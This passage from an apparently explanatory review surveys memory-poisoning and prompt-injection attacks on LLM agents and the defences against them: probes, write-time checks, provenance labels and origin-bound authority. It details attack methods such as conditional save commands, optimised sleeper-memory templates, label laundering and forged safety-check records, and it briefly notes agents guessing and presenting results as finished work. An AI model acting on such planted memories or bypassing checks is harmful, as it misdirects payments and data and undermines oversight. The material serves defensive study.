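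One explanation is that a model can register an attack without being influenced by it. Wen and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish attacks from harmless prompts at every layer, but only changes to the hidden states in later layers affected whether the model obeyed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods of reading a model's internal signals on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each of two models. The table shows the AUROC of two of the methods, separately for attacks that the model obeyed and attacks that it resisted.

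| Detector and model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at detecting attacks that did no harm. A blatant instruction is easy for the probe to detect and for the model to reject, while a subtle one may produce a weaker signal and have more effect. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, was better at detecting attacks that worked. The conflict Zou and colleagues propose is more plausible for this kind of signal, because an attack has to draw the model's attention to succeed.

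Gupta and Tembey had to adapt PIShield to their test, and their attacker never saw the detectors' scores, so the results don't show how either detector would hold up against someone trying to evade it. Attention Tracker also flagged at least 98% of the clean inputs that Zou and colleagues gave it from two long-document datasets, which is a serious weakness in practice.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes, one to detect a planted instruction and one to predict whether the model will obey it. The probes draw on largely different parts of the model. The harness blocks a document only if both probes raise an alarm, which avoids rejecting documents whose attacks the model would have resisted. In one task, this cut such rejections from 100% to at most 12.4%, while no more than 3.8% of attacks got past the defence and controlled the model. But because blocking requires both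 alarms, an attacker has to fool only one of the probes.

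## How memory gets poisoned, and what can be caught when it is written

Poisoned memory does harm only if the assistant stores something false or hostile, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The source email or document is usually still available for comparison when the assistant writes the memory, so that is a natural point to check it.

### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four "write channels" through which text reaches an agent's long-term memory. They differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

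The simplest way to add something to an assistant's memory is an explicit command. The user tells the assistant to remember that the printing firm has changed banks, and the assistant saves that. A command planted in an email can have the same effect.

Under a standing policy, the developer instructs the agent to save anything important or useful, and the model determines what qualifies. An email that simply states new bank details may well qualify, since payment details are useful.

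When the context window fills up or a session ends, the model summarises what it has read and saves the result. A claim that appears in several places tends to look important, so it often ends up in the summary. An attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger the summary while the hostile text is still in the window.

After finishing a new kind of task, some agents also write down the steps as a skill they can reuse. If a hostile document added a step, such as downloading settings from the attacker's website, that step becomes part of the skill. An agent that revises its own skills may then build on the hostile step because it ran without an error.

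The last three channels can all store text that contains no command to remember anything, so a detector that looks for such commands may miss it.

### A memory that already has something in it

Early research on memory poisoning assumed conditions that favoured the attacker. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory, and planted examples there that a trigger phrase would later retrieve. MINJA, from 2025, needed only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share a memory. The attacker asks questions that contain a false premise, such as that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. The agent saves these exchanges and later uses them as examples when answering other users. In the reported tests of MINJA, over 95% of injections succeeded, and over 70% of attacks achieved their goal on most datasets.

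Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack under more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used 50 versions of the false premise to try to make a health-records agent answer a question about one patient's stay in intensive care using another patient's data. When the memory started empty, the attack worked 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B.

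They then added six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. The genuine records resembled the later question more closely than the poisoned ones did, so the agent had correct examples to follow. Retrieving more records brought some of the risk back. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack worked 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. (The attacker also sent four hostile queries instead of two in those runs, but that change made little difference by itself.)

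### From a stored note to a changed action

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, that measures whether an attack enters an agent's memory and whether it affects the agent's later responses. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, the agent does a task that involves a malicious document, and a language model checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's message. The user then makes a related request in a new session, and the language model checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted memory.

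The tests used two personal agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Each end-to-end figure in the table is the share of attacks that entered memory multiplied by the share of those that later influenced the agent.

| Attack | HERMES, stored | HERMES, end to end | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 43% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
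| Conditional command | 76% | 70% | 68% | 9% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 85% | 59% | 45% | 5% |
| False fact without a command | 65% | 27% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Fake record of a past success | 73% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Hostile step in a new skill | 58% | 36% | – | – |

A conditional command tells the agent to save something if the user gives a common reply, such as "yes". The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question, the user agrees, and the agent writes the attacker's text to memory. OpenClaw stored far more of these than plain commands, perhaps because the user's reply looked like permission.

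HERMES and OpenClaw stored conditional commands at similar rates (76.00% and 67.89%), but stored commands influenced the later session far more often on HERMES (92.76%) than on OpenClaw (13.79%). Overall, about 70% of the commands were stored and then influenced the later session on HERMES, compared with about 9% on OpenClaw.

The difference comes mostly from how the agents load their memory. HERMES copies its saved memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, so a poisoned note is always present. In OpenClaw, a stored note reaches the model only if the model searches its memory and the search finds the note. HERMES also saves information more freely and summarises sooner, which helps explain why it stored 65% of the plain false facts and OpenClaw stored only 8%.

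Remembering more also makes an agent more useful on long projects, and MPBench doesn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw failed to save or look up. The results also come from a single model. In the email, messaging and web cases, the hostile text arrived in a block labelled as external data instead of through a real tool call, so the rates could differ in actual use.

### Commands are easier to catch than facts

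Dash and colleagues divided their attacks by whether the text contained a visible sign of manipulation. "Strong-signal" attacks contain commands to remember something, conditional triggers or obvious repetition. "Weak-signal" attacks read like ordinary information, such as a network guide that gives the attacker's website as the normal place to re-enter a password.

PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injections, caught 84% of the strong-signal attacks but only 43% of the weak-signal ones. It flagged 1% of the harmless cases. PIGuard, the small classifier trained to avoid flagging harmless input, caught 52% of the strong-signal attacks and 18% of the weak-signal ones. CommandSans caught 68% and 28%, but it also flagged 45% of the harmless cases, which would make it hard to use as an alarm.

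Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of weak-signal attacks to 47%, but it caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks, and its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. PromptArmor did slightly worse overall after Dash and colleagues adapted it.

The gap was even wider in a test of an office assistant much like the one in the running example. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent the assistant emails and calendar invitations that contained, for instance, a false notice that a colleague's address had changed. If the assistant stored the notice, the user's next message to that colleague could go to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, about 98% of the attacks entered memory, and about 60% changed what the assistant did later.

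Torres and colleagues wrote each attack twice, once as an order and once as a polite request or polite statement of a supposed fact. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the orders and 6% of the polite versions. The model seemed to rely mainly on an authoritative tone to identify attacks.

### Sleeper memories

In a "sleeper" attack, a document causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory has no effect until a relevant request comes up. *Hidden in Memory* describes an attack template that works with almost any false memory the attacker chooses. An automated search revised the template after each failure until assistants reliably stored the false memory it contained. The researchers then tested the template on 700 combinations of false memories and documents, which included news articles, legal filings and code.

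The table shows results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In these tests, the model itself decided what to save, and the later requests were on related topics.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
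| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The researchers tested the two later stages on the same planted memories for every model, whether or not that model would have stored them, so multiplying the columns doesn't give the end-to-end success rate. They estimated that rate separately, at 3% to 66% for memories meant to trigger actions and 41% to 74% for memories meant to change the assistant's conversation, such as a false preference for a brand. On unrelated requests, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time because the assistant rarely retrieved the memory.

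Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the memories about actions but 64% of those about preferences and beliefs. When an attack failed, it was more likely than the other models to refuse openly rather than ignore the instruction without comment. The software around the model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers tested it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

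An earlier method, which put the false memory in a fake user review, got only 2.5% of the action memories into GPT-5.5's memory, compared with 91.5% for the optimised template. Testing only the earlier method would have understated the model's vulnerability. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. This confirms that the attack works on real products, but not how often, because they chose attacks that had already succeeded.

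Telling models not to save memories from outside documents protected some much better than others. With a simple warning, GPT-5.5 still stored 95% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. An automatically optimised warning reduced the rate to 1.2%, but the rate rose to 15% when the attacker adapted to the warning. On Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6% to 65%. Claude and Gemini stored none of these false memories under the same warning, even after the attacker adapted.

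Detectors looked more promising. A scanner built on Gemma 4 26B scored above 0.96 at locating the planted passage so that the harness could remove it. Probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another. Aligning the two models' hidden states raised its AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

These scores come from comparing clean documents with documents that contain the attack template. The template is always an instruction to store something, so the results don't show whether a scanner or probe would notice a false statement presented as ordinary information. AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms there would be at a practical threshold. Timing can also be a problem, because some assistants use a separate program to write memories after the conversation, when the assistant has already read the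 hostile document.

### Plain false statements

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested about the simplest attack possible, adding false statements in ordinary language to an agent's memory. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an agent answers questions from a long history of chats. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a false answer and three short exchanges that stated it. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false answer was 15. The 360 planted exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory.

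The agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted exchange ranked first in the search results for every question because its wording closely matched the question. The memory also held about 250 genuine exchanges for each question, but this didn't give the protection that Sunil and colleagues found in a well-filled memory. Their result may depend on the attacker not wording the false record like the question.

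Before storing a text, the system checked it in four stages for malformed input, passwords and other secrets, known injection phrases, and finally anything a language model considered an attack. It refused none of the 360 false statements, but it caught 83.2% of the planted instructions in a separate benchmark. It also flagged 3.5% of the harmless texts in NotInject.

The 83.2% makes the detector look somewhat better than it is, since the search for secrets could catch 62% of those attacks by itself and the injection rules added none. But Karunanidhi's main argument applies to any detector that reads only the new text, however good it is. Nothing in the sentence about 15 playlists distinguishes it from a true one. To reject it, the detector would need the user's actual number of playlists, and if that were already available, the agent wouldn't need the memory.

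A check that also reads the existing memory can notice that 15 contradicts an earlier 20, but the contradiction doesn't show which number is right. People delete playlists and printing firms change banks, so an assistant that rejected every contradiction could never learn about a real change. To find out whether the printing firm has changed banks, somebody has to check with a source the attacker doesn't control, for example by calling the firm on a number the user already had.

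Karunanidhi's experiment assumes that the attacker can get a false statement submitted for storage as ordinary chat. MPBench suggests that this step is often difficult, since OpenClaw stored only 8% of its false facts. An agent that saves little will keep out many false facts without recognising them as false, but it will also fail to save some true ones.

### Records that are harmless by themselves

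An attacker can also spread the attack across several notes. One email might mention that the printing firm uses two accounts, another that the newer account clears payments faster, and a third might give the newer account's number. Each note is plausible, and the assistant goes wrong only when it retrieves them together.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of attack with single harmful records and with dormant records, which take effect only in a particular situation. It tests ten models on a benchmark of 1,227 cases. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response.

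| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| PromptGuard | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Favouring reliable sources when retrieving | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

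The consistency check stopped most attacks that used a single record but let through many more of those split across several records. A check that judges one record at a time can't detect how three records will combine. But a split attack often fails if the agent retrieves only some of the pieces. In tests of the write-time defences, 39% of the split attacks got into memory but failed for this reason. When the agent retrieved all the pieces, about 84% of the attacks worked.

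The combined defence used a write-time check, a filter for unusual records and a preference for reliable sources. It did best against all three kinds of attack, and the agents' accuracy on clean tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%.

Write-time checks can evidently catch many dormant records, which do no harm until the right situation arises. The language model judge reduced the success of dormant attacks from 77% to 19%. Gao and colleagues argue that dormancy makes these records a structural blind spot for write-time checks. But their own example is a standing order to copy an outside address on the end-of-month financial report, which a careful check could question when the assistant stores it. A dormant record that looked like a normal company rule would be much harder to reject.

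### Asking where an instruction came from

A language model asked to judge how trustworthy a new memory seems can reject harmless memories or accept poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score by combining a language model's judgment with checks for dangerous code and suspicious phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, but 54 of the 82 were poisoned.

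A more specific question can work better. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between assistants through shared files. An assistant reads a poisoned file and saves two things to memory: a false belief and an instruction to copy both into the documents it writes. Other people's assistants then read those documents. The researchers tested whether a classifier that takes little compute could catch the attack by reading the stored memories.

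The researchers first asked the classifier whether the memories showed signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 poisoned lists of memories and none of 104 harmless ones, but the harmless lists contained only facts and preferences. When the researchers added legitimate instructions to 24 harmless lists, such as a user's rule to confirm the total before ordering, the classifier flagged all 24 because it was detecting instructions in general.

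They then asked the classifier whether any instruction appeared to come from someone other than the user. It still flagged every poisoned list made with the main attack template, and its false alarms on legitimate instructions fell from 24 of 24 to four of 24. Those four were data-handling instructions, such as archiving chat logs every week, which resemble orders to send data out. The classifier also caught 11 of 12 versions of the attack written in different styles.

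The classifier's only input was the wording of the memories, so it had to infer where each instruction came from. An attacker could try to exploit this by making an instruction sound like the user's own preference. Twenty-four examples are also too few to measure a false alarm rate precisely. The question is about instructions, so it offers little protection against false beliefs. With the original question, the classifier flagged only one of five false beliefs that came without an instruction.

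Torres and colleagues built the source of a memory into the decision to store it. In one version of their policy, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on four measures: how identifiable and trusted its origin is (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), how much its type could direct the agent (*t*), and how useful it will be (*u*). The harness stores the candidate only if

0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t*(1 − *o*) < 0.6.

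For an instruction (*t* = 1) in an email from an untrusted sender (*o* = 0.2), the second expression is 0.8, so the harness rejects the instruction. For contact details (*t* = 0.1) from the same sender, it is only 0.08. If the model rates the details as essential (*u* = 1), the first expression is at least 0.6 even when their reliability is zero, and the harness stores them. A false change of address can therefore pass easily. An instruction in a client's email (*o* = 0.5) also passes the second test. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this policy let in at least 70% of the hostile memories.

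In a stricter version, the judge model answers seven questions about each candidate memory, including whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. Any memory that looks able to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way is rejected outright. A second model then checks for signs that the candidate has hijacked the first. With the three larger models, this version let in about 15% of the hostile memories on average, and it reduced accuracy only slightly in a simulated working week that included genuine changes of plan. With the small Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it let in 77%. Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew the questions and could write their emails to satisfy them.

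## Deciding how far a stored memory may be trusted

Checks made when a memory is stored miss some poisoned memories, especially false statements that read like ordinary facts. The agent therefore needs another defence when it retrieves a memory and acts on it. By then the agent has proposed a specific action, so the harness can check whether the memory's source is trustworthy enough for that action.

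Suppose the office assistant's note about the printing firm's new bank account came from a web page that looks like the firm's own, and the user asks for a payment in June. The note would read the same whether the page was genuine or forged.

### Ranking memories by source

An agent's memory usually holds far more than the model can read at once, so software scores each item against the request and passes on the best few. Provenance-weighted ranking gives extra points to items from trusted sources. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Its score is a sum of five terms, two of which matter here:

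score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the request. Trust depends only on the channel the memory came from. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages, 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and up to 1 for the system itself. Aegis shipped with the weights *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15.

If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks one from the user's conversations when its advantage in similarity is greater than

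0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the shipped weights, this margin is 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. In Karunanidhi's false-fact attack, the planted statements had a similarity advantage of 0.32, well above the margin, because their wording echoed the questions. The agent's accuracy was 0.317, compared with 0.300 when the ranking ignored trust, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to *w*ₛ = 0.45 and *w*ₜ = 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. Accuracy improved to 0.475, but the only untrusted items in that memory were the false ones, so the label alone was enough to identify them. Two further tests removed this advantage. In one, Karunanidhi also labelled about a fifth of the harmless conversation as untrusted, but none of the passages that held the answers. In the other, there was no attack, but the passages with the answers were untrusted.

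| Untrusted items in memory | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False statements only | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False statements and harmless conversation | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The passages with the answers, no attack | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The 0.7000 figure is somewhat inflated, because the stronger weight also removed a lot of irrelevant conversation. In the last test, the model received none of the passages containing the answers to the 120 questions. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is at least safer than inventing an answer.

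This collapse happens because similarity can't exceed 1, so with a margin of 0.544, any trusted item with a similarity above about 0.46 ranks above every untrusted item. A memory with 250 exchanges on related subjects has many such items. If the printing firm really had changed banks, the assistant might never retrieve its note about the new account, because older notes about the firm would fill all the places.

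Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in this formula, because an attacker can word a memory to raise its similarity score by about as much as the scores of genuine memories differ. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only two weights with one embedding model, and a weight between them might do less badly.

The proposed alternative, which Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested, is to cap how many of the retrieved places untrusted items may fill. However well an attacker worded false statements, they couldn't fill more places than the cap allowed, and genuine outside information could still be retrieved. The cap would have to be low. In the undefended test, false statements filled three of the 15 places (20%) and that was enough to bring accuracy down to 0.300, so a cap of three would have admitted all of them.

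### How a memory loses its label

Ranking and caps both rely on the source label being right. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways an attacker can "launder" an untrusted item so that it looks trusted:

- **The agent's own summary.** The assistant writes down the new account number in its own words, and the harness records the assistant as the author.
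- **A trusted tool's echo.** The assistant copies the number into the company's supplier list. When it later looks up the firm, the number comes back from a tool that the harness trusts.
- **Repeated claims.** The attacker puts the same number on several websites, and software that looks for agreement counts them as confirmation.

Even without an attacker, an agent's memory often gives a claim more authority than its source had. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 350 pairs of conversation histories to test this. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user made it, and in the other it came from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as a third party's report. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory-writing prompt and model tested, some of the unauthorised claims were stored as if the user had made or approved them. The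 remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of the claims. On average, the models stored 26% of the unauthorised claims, and about two-thirds of those gained authority they shouldn't have had.

Once a memory's source is lost, a model can't recover it from the text. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories without sources, the agents took an action in 50.3% of the cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of the cases where it was allowed. Mentioning the source in the memory's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a correct, separate label reduced them to 5.8%, and doing both reduced them to 2.7%. In a complete pipeline, where a model worked out the labels itself, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

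Summarizing a memory can also remove the uncertainty in the original. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that a colleague called Alice had been promoted. Both products rewrote every remark as a plain fact about her access rights. Agents that read "Alice's clearance is admin" wrongly granted access in 81% of cases, and adding a fake reference to an official system made no difference. When the memory included the word "probably", the rate was between zero and 40%, depending on the model.

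Tagging the stored claim as "unverified" helped only partly, and telling the agents to distrust memory made them refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. But when Kwon gave three of the models an authoritative staff directory to check, those models made every decision correctly. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one may contain errors.

The harness can preserve trust labels through a summary by giving each claim the label of its least trusted source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, except for claims the user has confirmed. The harness has to apply the rule to each claim separately. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest label found anywhere in the conversation, the agents completed only 5.1% of the legitimate tasks, because almost every conversation includes some untrusted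 text.

*SMSR* (2026) makes a mathematical case for recording the source when the harness stores the memory. It argues that a fixed filter that checks only the text at retrieval can't guarantee protection against an attacker with unlimited attempts, because the attacker can always find fluent wording that passes. This result concerns the worst case, so such a filter might still stop many real attacks.

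### Tying permission to origin

In Louck's own defence, the harness sets what each memory may be used for when storing it. Only information from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment, a change of settings or sending data out. Anything the agent or a tool derives from outside information can't support one either, however harmless it looks. The harness labels each memory by the channel it came through and ignores the text, so describing an account number on a web page as "bank-confirmed" doesn't make it trusted.

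Before each consequential action, ordinary code runs this check:

1. Pick out the value that matters for security, such as the account number in a payment.
2. Look for untrusted memories behind that value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Otherwise, count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. If there are fewer, look for a fresh authorisation from the user for this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
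5. Otherwise, refuse.

Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and don't draw on the same data. The user's authorisation can be used only once, for a specific tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't change the account number after the user has agreed.

In the printing firm example, the assistant's note descends from a web page, so the harness treats the account number as untrusted even though the assistant wrote the note. What happens in June then depends on the confirmations:

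| Situation | Trusted sources that confirm the account | User's authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page is forged | None | None | Refused |
| The attacker repeats the number on three websites | None | None | Refused |
| The change is genuine, and both the supplier register and the bank's checking service have it | Two | Not needed | Paid |
| The change is genuine, but only the supplier register has it | One | Given after phoning the firm | Paid |
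| The page is forged, and the user approves without checking | None | Given | Paid to the attacker |

The third row depends on where the register got its data. If an employee updated it from the same web page, the register isn't an independent source, but the harness might have no record of that. In the last row, the money is lost even though the rule works as designed.

Louck's rule also applies only to actions. If the user asks for the printing firm's account number, the assistant can still give the forged one, preferably with its source, and the user could then type it into the bank's website.

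### What the proofs and tests cover

Louck states three theorems. The first is that any rule that relies on a memory's text, or on an ancestry record that rewriting can break, lets some laundered attack through. The second is that an attack can succeed unless the harness records the memory's origin at write time. The third is that recording the origin is enough if only two independent confirmations or the user's fresh authorisation can lift the restriction.

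Louck checked these theorems with a program that explored every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. The safe design had 3,270 reachable states, and none broke the security rule. The program also checked that no single step could lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and Louck argued by hand that this extends to any number of memories and sessions.

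*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that hides untrusted memories from the main agent until a person or a checking model confirms the exact value. Proofs verified with the proof checker Lean show that only values the user typed, or that were confirmed in this way, can reach a sensitive tool. The proofs cover runs of any length with a single user, but they don't show that the values are true.

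Louck then compared origin-bound authority with other kinds of defence, using eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on the text | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of each memory's ancestry | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control that assumes memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
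| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

It also stopped all 1,152 attempts based on four published memory attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent. In a related test, not allowing confirmed outside information reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

The rule refuses any unconfirmed action based on untrusted information, and the tests supplied correct labels, so the zeros mostly confirm that the code follows the rule. Louck also wrote the competing defences, but gave each one favourable assumptions.

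In the more informative tests, trusted sources were compromised. No attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% did with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. When the two compromised sources belonged to the same organisation, the independence check stopped every attack.

All of this assumes that the harness labels every channel correctly. Xu and colleagues tested how their similar defence performs when labelling fails. About 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of user confirmations were forged, and about 11% succeeded when 10% of actions were marked as less risky than they were. Missing labels were safer because the harness treated anything unlabelled as untrusted. When 20% of labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of legitimate actions.

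A correctly identified channel can also carry bad text, as Alibaba Cloud's error messages did. The check also depends on the harness knowing which memory supplied the account number. If the model pieces the number together from several notes, the harness might not trace it back to the web page.

### What it costs to enforce labels

A harness can show source labels to the model and leave the decision to it, or it can enforce them. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two on 60 simulated sessions of back-office work, including payments to suppliers. For each of six models, the test planted 150 false details or standing instructions in documents. The table shows how many later led to a wrong action:

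| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for four of the models. When a trusted and an untrusted detail were both available, models that used one always chose the trusted one. Llama and Terra made mistakes when only the untrusted detail was available. A company still has good reason to enforce the labels, because it can't be sure its next model will follow them.

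Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The rate rose to 15% when the user approved half of them. The attacks used fixed wording, but a real attacker could also try to make the confirmation request more convincing.

Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user. It fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Each legitimate fact from outside needed one exchange with the user, and the harness then stored it as the user's own statement. So the assistant would ask about the printing firm's new account in June and pay without asking in July. This means fewer questions, but one careless approval would make a forged account trusted. Louck's single-use authorisation avoids that by asking again for each payment, unless two trusted sources confirm the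 account.

Showing labels without enforcing them made the cautious models ask more questions. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70–75% of requests without the user's help. The software merged the user's answers with older untrusted notes on the same subject and labelled the result untrusted, so the agent asked again. When labels were enforced, the harness kept trusted and untrusted memory separate.

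Source labels also help clean up memory after an attack. When Motwani told the harness to withdraw the hostile documents, it removed every planted item that had a source label. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved items stayed in memory. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories the clean-up also removed.

### Filtering forged records of past work

Some agents also store records of their own decisions to avoid repeating work. If the office assistant finds a note that it has already verified the printing firm's account, it may skip the check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that forges such notes. The attacker plants a few false records of a completed safety check, then adds more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The attacker can write to the memory directly and marks each record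 as the agent's own verified work, so the source labels are wrong from the start.

Their defence, SENTINEL, is a filter with five layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects words such as "skip" and "bypass".
2. A labelling step scores the declared source as 0 for the system or the agent, 0.4 for tools and other outside sources, and 1 for unknown sources.
3. A threshold rejects entries whose source score is too high.
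4. A second search looks for suspicious phrases and combines them with a risk score.
5. The Reasoning Guard examines anything that resembles a record of the agent's reasoning.

The Reasoning Guard checks each memory entry for five signs of forgery: a decision record from an outside source, a claim to more past cases than the memory contains, a high density of stock phrases, a perfect record over many cases, and an opening typical of forged logs. It scores each sign from 0 to 1, multiplies the total by 0.2 and rejects the entry if the result is above 0.5. An entry must therefore show at least three signs to be rejected.

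The attack made an undefended health-records agent skip its checks in all 50 trials on each of three models. SENTINEL reduced this to zero. It also cut the attack's success rate from 52% to 6% for a question-answering agent and from 48% to zero for a shopping agent. In the health-records test with GPT-4o-mini, removing the Reasoning Guard let the attack succeed every time, while removing any other layer made no difference.

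The filter rejected none of 326 harmless records, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.9%. However, the researchers had built the list of stock phrases from their own attack. When they tested an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the records, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection.

Forged labels also weaken simpler defences. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), which studies memory for agents that run on a user's own device, taking provenance into account cut the success rate of planted memories from about 80% to zero, but an attacker who could make an item look like the agent's own work regained some of that success. The harness therefore needs to keep its labels and confirmations where neither the agent nor its tools can write, such as the append-only log that Xu and colleagues recommend. A forged note that the bank had confirmed the printing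 firm's account would then have no matching entry in the log, so the payment would still need a real confirmation.

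## Instructions that leave the right action open

An underspecified instruction can lead an agent to cause harm even without an attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent to send Dana a contract when there are two Danas. In recent tests, agents often guessed the missing detail and acted on the guess, and many of the results looked like finished work.

### What an instruction can leave out

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into its goal, its context and its constraints. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the people, files and other inputs involved, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. Each of these can be missing, or it can be ambiguous, with wording that fits several readings.

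Suppose the user wants the office assistant to email the signed March contract to Dana Reyes in accounts and to keep it inside the firm. The request could fall short in six ways:

| Part of the task | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Sort out the March contract with Dana Reyes." | "This is about Dana Reyes and the March contract." |
| Context | "Send Dana the March contract." (There are two Danas.) | "Send the March contract." |
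| Constraint | "Send Dana Reyes the March contract, but be careful who sees it." | "Send Dana Reyes the March contract." |

The request in the bottom right corner is probably what most people would write, because they leave out rules they take for granted.

Whether a request is clear depends on the setting as well as the wording. "Send Dana the March contract" is clear if the address book lists only one Dana. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) therefore separates ambiguity, a property of language, from underspecification, in which several courses of action fit the request and the agent can't determine which one the user wants. To detect underspecification, a system has to check the address book as well as the sentence.

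ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, was an early attempt to treat missing details in instructions as a safety problem. It gives agents harmless but underspecified requests in a sandbox where a language model imitates the tools, then checks whether the agent's actions would have caused harm. Imitated tools are easy to build but may not respond as real ones would. Some newer benchmarks run real programs and check what the agent changed.

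### Guessing the target

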